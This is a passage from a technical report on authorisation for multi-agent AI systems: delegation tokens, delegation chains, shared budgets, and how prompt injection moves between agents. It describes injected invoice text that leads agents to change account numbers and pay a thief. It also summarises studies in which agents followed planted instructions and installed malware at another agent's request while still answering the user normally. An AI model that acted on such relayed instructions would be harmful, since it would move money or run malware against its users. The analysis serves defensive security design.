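| Pay 12,000 euros that the company owes | No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Change a supplier's account number | Yes | No | Perhaps | Refuse |
| Pay 9,800 euros on the thief's invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

Deployed systems can already limit an agent to actions that both it and its user are allowed to take. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes the effective permission of an application acting for a user as the intersection of what each may do. That intersection does not include the task, so a payment system that applied only this part of the rule would allow the payment to the thief.

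The rule fails more badly when an agent has its own broad service account, an account that belongs to software instead of a person. Microsoft illustrates this with the Files.Read.All permission. An application that uses it on Ana's behalf can read only the files that Ana can read. If an administrator grants the permission to the application itself, the application can read every file in the organisation.

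Now suppose the company gives the payments agent a service account with a limit of 100,000 euros, because the whole finance department uses the agent. Ana asks it to pay 12,000 euros, and the payment system finds the amount within the limit and pays. Ben works in the warehouse and has no right to approve payments, but if he can message the agent, his request succeeds too, because the payment system checks only the service account's rights. The company could program the agent to check who is asking, but an attacker who compromised the agent could bypass that check. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which have the same weakness if the service receives only the key.

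Using delegation for some requests doesn't remove the problem if the agent keeps permissions of its own. Compass Security (2026) found that Microsoft's agent identities can receive group memberships, administrative roles, delegated permissions and application permissions. An agent with both delegated and application permissions could fail to open a file with Ana's token and succeed with its own. According to Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, access rules aimed at an agent identity don't cover on-behalf-of traffic, because the system evaluates the signed-in user. A rule that a company wrote to restrict its payments agent might therefore have no effect when the agent works for Ana.

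### The confused deputy

A program with two sources of authority can use the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows this with a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier, when Hardy's employer, Tymshare, sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. To collect statistics on the compiler's use, Tymshare let it write files in the directory where those statistics were kept, which also held the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

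Hardy could find no faulty line of code. Writing to whatever file the customer named was correct behaviour until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Blocking writes to the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and blocking writes to the whole directory would stop people who had a legitimate reason to write there. The compiler was using the customer's authority for one job and its own for the other, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one to apply. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed to choose among more than two.

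Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write through it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no such capability to hand over.

An agent that many employees share is in the compiler's position. Suppose Ben asks the finance agent for a supplier's bank details, which he has no right to see. The agent looks them up through its service account, the database accepts the query because the agent is authorised, and Ben gets his answer without needing a clever prompt. If the agent instead queries the database with a token whose subject is Ben, the database can refuse.

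Delegation is harder in group conversations. If Ana and Ben share a channel, the agent may fetch the bank details with Ana's token and post them where Ben can read them. Restricting the agent to what every member may see would prevent this, but then adding one person with few permissions could leave it unable to do much. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared by a team.

Delegation also does little to stop the thief's invoice. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an orchestrator only to summarise invoices. An email contains text requesting a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The payment service then receives a valid credential. A read-only token would stop that payment, but Ana can't use one because her task involves payments.

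### From a goal to a list of permissions

Ana gives the orchestrator a goal. Software then has to choose a plan, work out which operations the plan involves and request scopes that cover them. Some of what Ana meant can be lost at each step.

The plan affects how much authority the agent needs. Zhou and Zhang argue that giving an agent exactly the permissions its plan requires can still be excessive if a less intrusive plan would work. They want the agent to look first for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has, and to request more only if it finds none. Ana's agents could pay only the invoices whose account numbers match the supplier records and leave the rest for her. That plan needs no permission to edit supplier records, and the thief's invoice would go to Ana.

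Even with a good plan, the system may drop the limits on a permission when it issues a token. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly as a policy, but the token it issues contains only a general permission to send mail. The mail service would accept any message to anyone, because the token is valid and doesn't include the user's limits.

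In simplified form, let P be the set of effects the user approved and E the set of effects the credentials and checks allow. The translation is safe if E ⊆ P, meaning the system allows nothing outside what the user approved. In the example, P contains one email, while E contains every email the agent could write to every address it could reach. Blocking some approved actions does not violate the condition, but the agent gets less work done.

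More detailed scopes would help a little, but Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that they don't solve the problem, because a scope typically permits a type of operation, such as a transfer, while the user wants one operation with a particular amount and recipient. Adding a limit to the scope leaves the recipient open, and covering every combination of amount and recipient would require an enormous number of scopes. Some values also don't exist when the user gives permission. If Ana says "pay this week's invoices", neither she nor the authorisation server knows the amounts until someone opens the messages. A general spending limit isn't enough either, since Ana's 10,000-euro limit doesn't mean that she wants 9,800 euros paid on a bill for 980.

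Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a request for permission include details such as the amount and payee. Sharma and colleagues object that users would then have to confirm every step. That seems too strong for Ana's case, since one request could list several payments for her to approve together. But an agent would have to read the invoices before making that request, and Ana would have to notice the wrong account number in the list.

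Sharma and colleagues propose that each service read the user's task and work out which calls to expect. A language model translates the task into a formula once, before the work starts, and fixed rules then check each call against it. Services sign the values they return, so the agent cannot alter a balance or a price between services. In the researchers' tests, the system allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls with changes such as a different recipient or amount.

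They built the test themselves and assumed that users write unambiguous tasks and review them carefully. "Pay this week's invoices" is ambiguous. The method would probably stop the records agent from changing the account number, because nothing in Ana's task calls for that. It might well allow payment of a false invoice from a supplier already on file, since the mail server's signature would be genuine even though the message was false.

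### Approval during a task

Some decisions have to wait until the agent knows the details. If the orchestrator finds an invoice with a new account number, the company may want Ana to approve it before any money moves. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a program request this without sending Ana's browser anywhere. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify the steps:

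1. The payments agent authenticates to the authorisation server and sends a request with the scope it wants and a hint that identifies Ana.
2. The server returns a reference number at once and contacts Ana on a separate device, usually her phone.
3. Ana authenticates to the server on that device and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the agent receives a token. It can check back repeatedly, wait for a notification and then collect the token, or have the server send the token directly.

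The agent never sees Ana's credentials and cannot create the token itself, but it can influence what she reads. The request can include a short binding message, which appears on both devices so that Ana can match the prompt to the transaction. The agent's program supplies that message, so a compromised program could write "Weekly invoices" and leave out the new account number. A payment system that needs informed approval should show Ana the amount and account from the request it will execute.

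CIBA also allows a secret user code that a request must include before a prompt goes to the phone, which makes it harder to flood someone with prompts. An agent working while Ana is away would need a stored copy, and storing the code would defeat much of its purpose.

Many agents show an "Approve" button in their own window. Clicking it sends a message only to the agent's program, not to the authorisation server or the payment system. A compromised program could display 980 euros and request 9,800, or skip the question and proceed as if Ana had clicked. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that such a click is not an authorisation by itself. The agent should turn it into a request to the authorisation server, which makes the final decision and issues a grant that the service can verify.

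Zhou and Zhang give a related warning about restricting what a source can reply. A workflow might ask whether a draft is approved for release and accept only "yes" or "no." A "yes" contains almost no information, but it can cause confidential data to leave the company, so the system still has to check that whoever answered had the right to approve.

CIBA works better for a customer paying at a till than for an agent halfway through a long job. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that it handles mid-task approval poorly and that standards bodies may need to do more work on this. Otsuka and colleagues argue that it cannot scale to the number of requests that autonomous agents make. Better protocols also don't solve the separate problem of how carefully people review approval prompts.

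### The dispute over existing standards

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload that existing standards can cover with some extensions. They argue that many new proposals reinvent existing methods and risk producing systems that don't work together. South adds that if each vendor built its own agent identity system, companies would have to maintain several security models, each with its own weaknesses. South considers OAuth adequate when an agent works within one organisation while the user is present, as in the example of Ana on a Monday morning.

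The recent failures also support this side. ServiceNow shipped the same secret to every customer, and the exposed MCP servers had no login, so a new protocol would not have helped people who weren't using the old ones. A token also doesn't have to express every condition. Kasselman and colleagues expect the service to combine the token with its own policies, so the payment system could use the token to identify Ana and her agent, then check the invoice against the company's purchase orders.

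Critics reply that OAuth fits software whose behaviour someone can describe in advance. It works best when the authorisation server knows the client, but agents increasingly connect to services they have never used. MCP addressed this by letting any program register itself, which South says creates large numbers of anonymous clients. Kasselman and colleagues point to a newer option, in which a program publishes its description at a web address that also serves as its identifier. This shows who controls the address, but not whether they deserve trust.

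OAuth also assumes a fairly fixed purpose. Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay the same after issue, while an agent may take actions that nobody listed in its scope. They propose checking every action against both the agent's identity and the authority delegated to it at that moment, including conditions such as being on the company network. Existing standards can do part of this, since a service can ask the authorisation server whether a token is still active before accepting it, but that check doesn't show whether this payment belongs to Ana's task.

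The final assumption is that the user pays attention. OAuth's approval screen works when someone connects a calendar to a new app and reads a short list of permissions. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply, and to approve them by reflex. Sharma and colleagues expect users to switch on automatic approval. South also points out that instructions to agents are less clear than a button click, which records a definite choice. An agent given a forwarded email thread, or a scanned invoice and a voice command, has to work out what the user meant to permit.

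The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Otsuka and colleagues, who are among the critics, accept that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues does not cover how to translate a goal into permissions, which is where the critics find most of the problems. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether conditions such as "only invoices we owe" belong in the authorisation protocol or in checks at the service. Ana's company can probably manage with existing standards, because its payment system can compare each invoice with the purchase orders. The critics have a better case when a user tells an agent to "sort out this customer's complaint", because no record lists which refunds, messages or account changes that should include.

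## How agents pass authority on to other agents

When Ana asks for the week's invoices to be paid, she approves access for the orchestrator only. The orchestrator passes part of her authority to the payments agent, which calls the payment system. A sequence of principals like this is called a delegation chain. Before moving any money, the payment system should be able to check that the authority started with Ana and that no one in the chain expanded it.

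### Forwarding a token and exchanging it

The orchestrator's token from Ana's login covers everything the task might need: reading the mailbox, editing supplier records and approving payments. The easiest way to get the sub-agents working is to send each a copy. The mail agent, which reads messages from strangers, then holds a token that can approve payments. An attacker who takes over the mail agent can use that token directly at the payment system, without fooling the orchestrator or the payments agent.

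Forwarding a token also weakens two checks. The mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system must all accept the same token, so none of them can require a token issued for it alone. The payment log attributes every request to the orchestrator, because the server issued the token to the orchestrator. Kasselman and colleagues call it an anti-pattern when a tool forwards the token it received to the services behind it. Surapani and colleagues call the general problem "authority drift", meaning that by the time a request reaches a tool, the permission behind it has become broader, harder to attribute or longer-lived than what the user granted.

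With token exchange, the authorisation server issues a new token for each hop:

| Hop | Subject | Current actor | Audience | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to orchestrator | Ana | None (the orchestrator appears as the client) | Authorisation server | Read mailbox, edit supplier records, approve payments |
| Orchestrator to payments agent | Ana | Orchestrator | Payments agent | Approve payments |
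| Payments agent to payment system | Ana | Payments agent | Payment system | Approve payments |

The mail agent gets a separate token that only permits reading the mailbox, so a thief who steals it can read invoices but not pay them. The token that finally reaches the payment system could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
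    "act": { "sub": "invoice-orchestrator" }
  },
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "scope": "payments:approve",
  "exp": 1796029500
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before. In a longer chain, the earliest actor would be nested deepest. Under RFC 8693, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, a service making an access decision must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the company bars payments from passing through the mail agent, a payment system that follows the standard can't use the nested fields to enforce that rule, though it can log them.

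The nested fields also contain only identities. An expiry time or an audience has no meaning inside `act`, so the token doesn't show what limits the orchestrator set when it passed the work on.

The standard also doesn't require those limits to get tighter. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that a client can receive wider scopes than an agent earlier in the chain held. Suppose the payments agent also asks for permission to edit supplier records. Ana has that right, so a server that checks only Ana's rights might grant it, even though the orchestrator passed on only the right to approve payments. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also distinguishes recording a chain from attenuating it, which means giving each recipient no more authority than the giver held.

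The broad token from Ana's login stays valid after the orchestrator exchanges it, unless the server makes tokens single-use.

### Recording the limits at each hop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose a remedy for several of these gaps. In their Internet-Draft, the orchestrator asks the authorisation server for a token that the payments agent will use at the payment system. The server adds a record of the transfer to a field called `delegation_chain`:

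```json
"delegation_chain": [
  {
    "delegator_id": "spiffe://example.com/invoice-orchestrator",
    "delegatee_id": "spiffe://example.com/payments-agent",
    "delegation_timestamp": 1796029200,
    "scope": "payments:approve",
    "operation_summary": "Pay this week's invoices",
    "delegator_signature": "...",
    "as_signature": "..."
  }
]
```

If the payments agent passed the work to another agent, the server would put a new record in front of this one. A record can also include a detailed policy, such as a rule that permits checking the stock of a single item.

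Before it signs, the server checks that the orchestrator's token is valid and permits delegation, and that the requested scope lies within the orchestrator's own. It can also stop and ask Ana for approval, which Liu and colleagues recommend before high-risk operations such as financial transactions, even if she has approved the agent before.

The authorisation server must sign every record. The draft recommends but doesn't require that the delegating agent also sign, with its own private key. With this second signature, someone who breaks into the authorisation server can't forge a delegation by the orchestrator, and the orchestrator's owner can't plausibly deny a real one. But the signature only confirms that the orchestrator delegated the task, so it would be just as valid on a delegation prompted by the thief's invoice.

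The payment system checks the signatures and confirms that the agent receiving authority in one record is the agent passing it on in the next. It also checks that the scope never grows. If the company has revoked the identity of any agent in the chain, including the earlier ones, the payment system must reject the token.

Scopes are simple to compare because the server only has to check that one list contains another. Comparing detailed policies can be impractical or even impossible, so the draft lets the payment system rely on the authorisation server's signature as evidence that the server compared them. One of the draft's examples shows the risk of relying on the signature. The first agent passes on permission only for the action "cart_op", but the agent that receives it passes on permission for "inventory_check". Read literally, the later rule allows an action that the earlier one forbids.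 This is probably a mistake in the example, but a service that relied on the signatures would miss the same mistake in a real token.

In a longer example, the user lets a shopping assistant "manage cart" and the assistant delegates inventory operations. The token records this as a medium-sized expansion of what the user said. Narrowing the authority at every later hop can't correct an agent's overly broad reading of the original request.

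Liu and colleagues estimate that each record also takes up 500 to 1,000 bytes. They suggest a maximum of five hops, so a chain of that length adds 2.5 to 5 kilobytes to the token. Many proxies reject web requests whose headers exceed 8 kilobytes. The server can store the chain and put only a reference in the token, but then the payment system has to make another request to fetch the chain.

### Narrowing authority without asking the server

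Token exchange needs the authorisation server at every hop. South considers this suitable for centrally managed systems, and points to Macaroons and Biscuit tokens for looser networks of agents. With either type of token, a holder can add restrictions without contacting the server, and the next holder cannot remove them.

A Macaroon does this with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. Each code becomes the key for the next:

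```
s0 = HMAC(k,  token identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only approve payments")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "expires at 09:05")
```

The issuer keeps the secret k and gives the orchestrator a token with the code s0. The orchestrator adds the restriction "only approve payments", computes s1, and passes the token to the payments agent with s1 in place of s0. The payments agent can add an expiry time in the same way. To remove the orchestrator's restriction, it would need s0, which it can't work out from s1. The payment system uses k to recompute the sequence of codes, compares the final code with the one in the token, and checks the request against every restriction.

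The payment system needs the secret key k to check a Macaroon, and anyone with k can create new tokens. If the mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system all check the same Macaroons, a break-in at any of them lets the attacker forge tokens for the other two.

Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures. Each block of a token contains a new public key, and the current holder has the private key that matches the one in the last block. To pass on less authority, the holder adds a block of restrictions, signs it with that private key, and hands over the token with only the new block's private key. The recipient can't cut the token back to an earlier block because it lacks that block's private key. Any service can check the token with the issuer's public key, which can't be used to forge one. Restrictions are written in Datalog, a logic language that can express conditions such as "this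 tool, up to this amount, before this time".

Biscuit defines a token, but not how agents identify themselves or how the token travels with a request. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, adds these parts. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) gives each agent an identifier linked to a public key and specifies where to put the token in MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. For one of Ana's invoices, the token might contain:

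```
Block 0  issued by Ana's company
         tools: read_mail, edit_records, approve_payment
         ceiling: 10,000 EUR   maximum depth: 3
Block 1  orchestrator to payments agent
         tools: approve_payment   ceiling: 980 EUR
         purpose: "pay one invoice"
Block 2  payments agent, after the payment
         status: completed   amount: 980 EUR
```

The verifier evaluates all the blocks together, so a block that would raise the ceiling or add a tool fails. Each delegation block must state a purpose. The completion block is optional. The agent that did the work writes it, so it shows who made the claim but not whether the claim is true.

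AIP adds little delay. Prakash measured 0.22 milliseconds of extra time for a tool call over HTTP with a simple one-hop token. In a test with an orchestrator, a specialist agent and a live language model, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. The tests all ran on one computer, with no real users and no network between data centres, and the test with the language model had only ten runs. A slower network would hardly change the conclusion, because AIP's extra time is so small compared with the model's.

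The security results are less informative. AIP rejected all 600 attempts in six kinds of attack, while plain signed tokens stopped four kinds. The two they missed, delegating too many times and leaving the purpose blank, are violations of AIP's own rules. Prakash compared AIP with no authentication and with plain signed tokens, but not with OAuth token exchange. The paper's claim that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain is also too strong. RFC 8693 defines nested `act` fields that can record the chain, though servers don't have to fill them in.

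When the orchestrator narrows a token offline, the authorisation server isn't notified of the delegation, so it can't refuse it or ask Ana first. The orchestrator also keeps its own, wider token, so narrowing limits what a compromised payments agent can do but not what a compromised orchestrator can do.

### Transaction tokens and authority between companies

The payment system may consist of several small services that check the limit, look up the supplier's account and instruct the bank. If they pass the payments agent's access token to one another, a thief who finds it in any of their logs can start a different payment. Transaction tokens prevent this. When the access token arrives, the payment system exchanges it for a short-lived transaction token containing Ana's identity, the amount and a unique transaction number. According to Kasselman and colleagues, nobody can use this token as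 an access token, use it for another transaction or change the amount.

*Transaction Tokens* (Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) limits these tokens to a single trusted domain, such as one company's internal systems. Prakash objects that the tokens don't narrow authority as they pass from service to service, because every service in the chain receives the same one. That matters less than it would for an access token, since a transaction token's authority covers one transaction. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the idea to chains of agents. Each time the work moves to another agent, a central service replaces the token and updates the description of the agent's context, but keeps the user and actor recorded at the start.

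Authority has to cross between companies when, for example, the orchestrator needs a delivery note from a supplier's portal. The portal accepts only tokens from the supplier's own authorisation server, which has no account for Ana. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a method called identity and authorisation chaining:

1. The orchestrator sends its token to the authorisation server of Ana's company and asks for a grant addressed to the supplier's server.
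2. The company's server returns a signed grant.
3. The orchestrator presents the grant to the supplier's server.
4. The supplier's server checks the signature and its own policy, then issues a token for the portal.

An agent inside the company can instead start from a transaction token, using the IETF's *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (2026). Kasselman and colleagues also describe a shortcut for companies whose software suppliers all trust the same identity provider, the service that handles employee logins. The agent uses the record of Ana's login to obtain the grant, so she doesn't have to log in again.

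In every version, the supplier's server must already trust the server that signed the grant. Agents that find each other through A2A cards can't create that trust themselves. The two companies may also give the same scope name different meanings. If "invoices:read" means Ana's invoices at one company and all invoices at the other, a correctly signed grant gives too much access. Liu and colleagues therefore require companies to interpret such terms consistently or map them explicitly at the boundary. They also warn that a full delegation chain shows the other company who the user is and how the first company's agents work together.

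A strict boundary can hurt the user too. In an example from *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), someone asks a personal assistant agent to secure a rental apartment. The delegation chain breaks at a company boundary, the system logs the event and stops, and the user loses a holding deposit. Under current authorisation standards, this would count as a success. The paper proposes putting a compensating action inside the token, so that a refusal triggers some form of recovery. That seems sensible for a deposit, but the token would then authorise an extra action, which an attacker might try to trigger by causing a refusal.

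### One limit shared by two agents

Suppose Ana sets a total limit of 10,000 euros for this week's invoices, in addition to her limit per payment. To finish sooner, the orchestrator starts two payment agents and gives each a token with a ceiling of 10,000 euros. Neither token exceeds Ana's total, so every attenuation check succeeds. Each agent then pays 10,000 euros, and the company spends 20,000 in total.

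If n agents share a total budget of B, attenuation limits each agent to at most B, but together they can spend up to n × B. Splitting a budget of 10,000 euros equally between two agents would keep their combined spending within the total, but then neither could pay a 7,000-euro invoice, even if none of the budget had been spent.

AIP doesn't prevent the overspending either. Its ceilings apply to each token separately, and Prakash leaves tracking the running total to the software around the agents. A single agent with a ceiling of 10,000 could spend that amount several times.

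Zhou and Zhang illustrate the same problem with an example of two purchasing agents and a user who wants one item. They propose a shared record of how much of the limit the agents have used or reserved. Each agent must reserve its share before acting, and the system must check how much is left and make the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both agents can read "10,000 remaining" at the same moment and proceed.

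A database can do this in a single statement. To reserve 9,000 euros:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET reserved = reserved + 9000
WHERE task = 'ana-week-49'
  AND reserved + 9000 <= total;
```

Once the first agent has reserved 9,000 euros, the second agent's attempt to reserve the same money fails, and the payment system refuses its payment. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system that uses this idea. The system reserves the amount, then issues a credential that works once, for one exact payment. The paper comes from ChainIT, which sells the system, and does not test the design against attacks.

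If a payment request times out before the bank replies, the payment may or may not have gone through. An ordinary program repeats the request with the same identifier, so the bank can recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent might instead split the request or switch to another tool, and the new requests would no longer match the old identifier. They recommend keeping the reservation until someone establishes whether the payment went through. In Ana's case, the first 9,000 euros would stay reserved, so two new payments of 4,500 would exceed the total and fail. If the total were 20,000, they would succeed, and the supplier might receive the money twice.

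All the agents have to use the same record, which must be outside their control. Within Ana's company, the payment system can keep it. If the agents spend through two companies' payment systems, neither system has the total unless the companies agree on a shared record.

### What a valid chain leaves open

An agent can have permissions that it didn't receive through the delegation chain. The records agent in Ana's company has standing permission to merge duplicate supplier entries. Suppose the mail agent, whose token only lets it read messages, asks the records agent to change an account number. If the records agent uses its standing permission to do so, the supplier database receives a valid credential, and Ana's narrowed tokens don't prevent the change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this pattern, in which an agent without a permission asks one that has it,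 and the recipient treats the request as legitimate. In a variant, the agent configures and starts a new agent to do what it may not do itself.

Chains also don't specify which permissions must not be combined. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that permits reading documents and sending email. An agent may need both permissions, but the token contains no rule against emailing a confidential document to an outsider. Tallam (2026) raises a related problem in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Two agents may each read only records they are allowed to read, and a third may then combine the results into a summary that the user has no right to see.

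Restrictions can also disappear when software translates them from one form into another, as when a policy that names one recipient becomes a general permission to send mail. Tallam reports such a case in which no attacker was involved. On a production platform for business AI, a gateway was supposed to limit each user's session to one shared workspace. When it failed to connect the session to the workspace, it fell back to a general login without alerting anyone, and later requests reached resources outside the workspace.

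In another failure on the same platform, the software reported that a user had entered a workspace even though the step that applied the restriction had failed. The user believed the workspace was isolated, and the audit record showed a delegation that had never happened. Engineers fixed both faults by making the request fail whenever the restriction couldn't be applied.

The platform also ran agents in containers (packages of software) that it hadn't built through a verified process. These agents could still present valid credentials. In a delegation chain, such an agent would have a correct identifier and a genuine signature, but nobody could show that it was running the intended code.

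Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza AI, acknowledges that three cases from one system are not proof. The workspace faults also concern a user's session rather than one agent handing work to another. They are still useful evidence because competent engineers made these mistakes in a comparatively simple setting, and a chain of four agents has more places to make them.

### How far the proposals have got

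Token exchange is a published IETF standard, and according to Prakash, the A2A protocol supports it. Most other standards for passing authority between agents are still drafts. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard let every service along a delegation chain trace the authority back to the person who granted it.

Transaction tokens are the furthest along in the standards process. The working group's last call for comments, which usually comes late in the process, was due to end on 10 April 2026 (IETF, 2026), and another draft followed in July. The draft by Liu and colleagues is an individual proposal in its first version, which expires on 8 December 2026. Liu and colleagues work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, so the proposal has some industry interest, but the working group hasn't adopted that version.

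The format proposed by Liu and colleagues also has competitors, including McGuinness's actor format. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways of preserving a chain of actors. An earlier proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), uses the same field name as Liu and colleagues, `delegation_chain`, but lists the hops in order starting from the user. Liu and colleagues list the most recent hop first, so software written for one format would read the other's chain backwards.

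Biscuit has libraries in several programming languages, and AIP has open-source code in Python and Rust, but Prakash reports no production use of AIP. An AIP token has no effect at a server that doesn't check it. Many tool servers don't even support ordinary OAuth, and a server that accepts only a static API key can't receive a delegation chain in any of these formats.

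## How a compromise spreads through messages between agents

With token exchange and a recorded delegation chain, the payments agent can confirm that a request came from the orchestrator and that the orchestrator was working for Ana. Neither check covers what the request asks for. An attacker who gets text into one agent can therefore affect the next without stealing a credential or forging a signature, because the first agent sends the second a genuine message.

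### An authentic sender and an authorised request

A message is authentic if it came from the sender it names and nobody changed it on the way. A request is authorised if the sender has the right to have that particular thing done. Suppose a colleague from the post room tells Ana that a letter has arrived asking the company to pay into a new account. Ana knows the colleague and believes the letter exists, but she wouldn't make the payment on that basis because the post room has no authority over payments.

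Software can check authenticity before a model gets involved. The receiving agent's program verifies the sender's credential and then adds the text of the message to the model's context. After that, the model decides how to act on the text, and it tends to treat a message from a known agent as something to carry out. The thief's invoice for 9,800 euros gets through Ana's workflow in four messages:

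| Message | Did the named sender send it? | May the sender ask for this? |
|---|---|---|
| The thief's email gives the mail agent a new account number and tells it to update the record and pay | Perhaps not, if the thief is posing as a supplier | No. A supplier can send a bill but can't change the company's records |
| The mail agent reports the amount and the account number to the orchestrator, and adds that the record needs updating | Yes | In part. It may report what an invoice contains, but not decide that a record should change |
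| The orchestrator asks the records agent to enter the new account number | Yes | Doubtful. Ana may edit records, but she only asked for invoices to be paid |
| The orchestrator asks the payments agent to pay 9,800 euros | Yes | No. Ana meant invoices that the company owes |

The payments agent never sees the small print in the invoice. It gets a request with a supplier and an amount from the agent that always sends it such requests, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions at this point would find nothing. *MESA* (2026) describes the same pattern for attacks in general. Malicious content can enter through a user, a tool, a compromised agent or a tampered channel, but legitimate agents then rework it and pass it along.

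In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a run can be unsafe even when every exchange in it is valid. This happens when a summary or handover drops the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision needs. They also warn against blaming every failure on the interaction between agents. By that standard, Ana's agents did not create a new weakness, since a single agent with all three of her permissions could also have paid the thief. But the messages between the agents undid the company's division of permissions.

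The thief's text must first go up to the orchestrator in the mail agent's report, which the orchestrator's model should treat as information. It must then go down to the records and payments agents as a task, which they are designed to carry out. Researchers have tested both directions.

### Why models follow text from other agents

Labels in a model's input mark which text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they are supposed to determine how much authority each piece of text has. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge where text comes from largely by its style.

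To compare how labels and writing style affect a model, researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a conversation in which some of the text was the model's own reasoning. With correct labels, the classifier rated that text as 85% likely to be reasoning. The figure was 83% after they removed the labels and 85% after they relabelled the entire conversation as user text, so the style of the text outweighed the label.

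The same measure predicted successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through planted text, the success rate was 2% for the texts the model confused least with a trusted role and 70% for those it confused most. Ye and colleagues did not test messages between agents, but Ana's orchestrator seems likely to have the same problem. Even if a label marks the mail agent's report as tool output, a sentence in it asking for an update to a supplier's account reads like something Ana would write.

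Whether an agent follows a planted instruction also depends on where the instruction appears. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted the same instructions in different places that an agent would read during a long task, covering 36 kinds of location in coding, tool use and office work. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's README or to-do file as when it was in a code or data file. This is understandable, since people do put instructions in README files. A report from another agent is probably closer to a README than to a data file, but these tests used single agents, so that still needs to be measured.

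Guo and colleagues also found that most failed attacks failed because the agent ignored the instruction rather than openly rejecting it. This makes attacks harder to detect. If the mail agent skips the small print in one invoice without reporting it, nobody learns that a thief is sending such invoices, and the next one may be worded better.

### Requests passed down to another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested what an agent does when another agent asks it for something harmful. The study covered 18 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models. Each model ran an agent that could execute commands on a test computer, and an attack counted as successful if the agent installed and started the researchers' malware.

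The malicious request reached the agent in one of three ways. A user made it directly, or the agent found it hidden in a document it had retrieved to answer an innocent question. In the multi-agent version, one agent read the poisoned document but could not run commands, so it asked a second agent that could. The researchers tried six versions of the prompt, up to three times each, and called a model vulnerable if any attempt worked.

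| Source of the request | Vulnerable models | Successful combinations of model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| A poisoned document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

One success in 18 attempts is a low bar, so the last column, which adds up the researchers' results for each prompt, shows the difference better. Most of the increase came from the more careful models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused all six prompts when they came from a document but ran five of the six when another agent asked. Llama 4 refused every prompt from users and documents but ran four from another agent. Claude Opus 4 went from one prompt to five. Models that already obeyed the document almost every time, such as Mistral Large, had little room to get worse.

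Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this because it worded the two kinds of request differently. The prompts for users and documents added urgent, manipulative language to the command, which may have alerted the careful models, while the first agent usually passed on only the bare command. The second agent's standing instructions also told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations. It's therefore hard to say how much of the effect came from the sender's identity and how much from the plainer wording. Either would help an attacker, and Ana's payments agent would receive a request that is both plainly worded and from a familiar sender.

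In 80 of the 88 combinations of model and prompt where the multi-agent attack succeeded, the user still received a correct answer to the original question. Ana would presumably get her usual report that the week's invoices had been paid.

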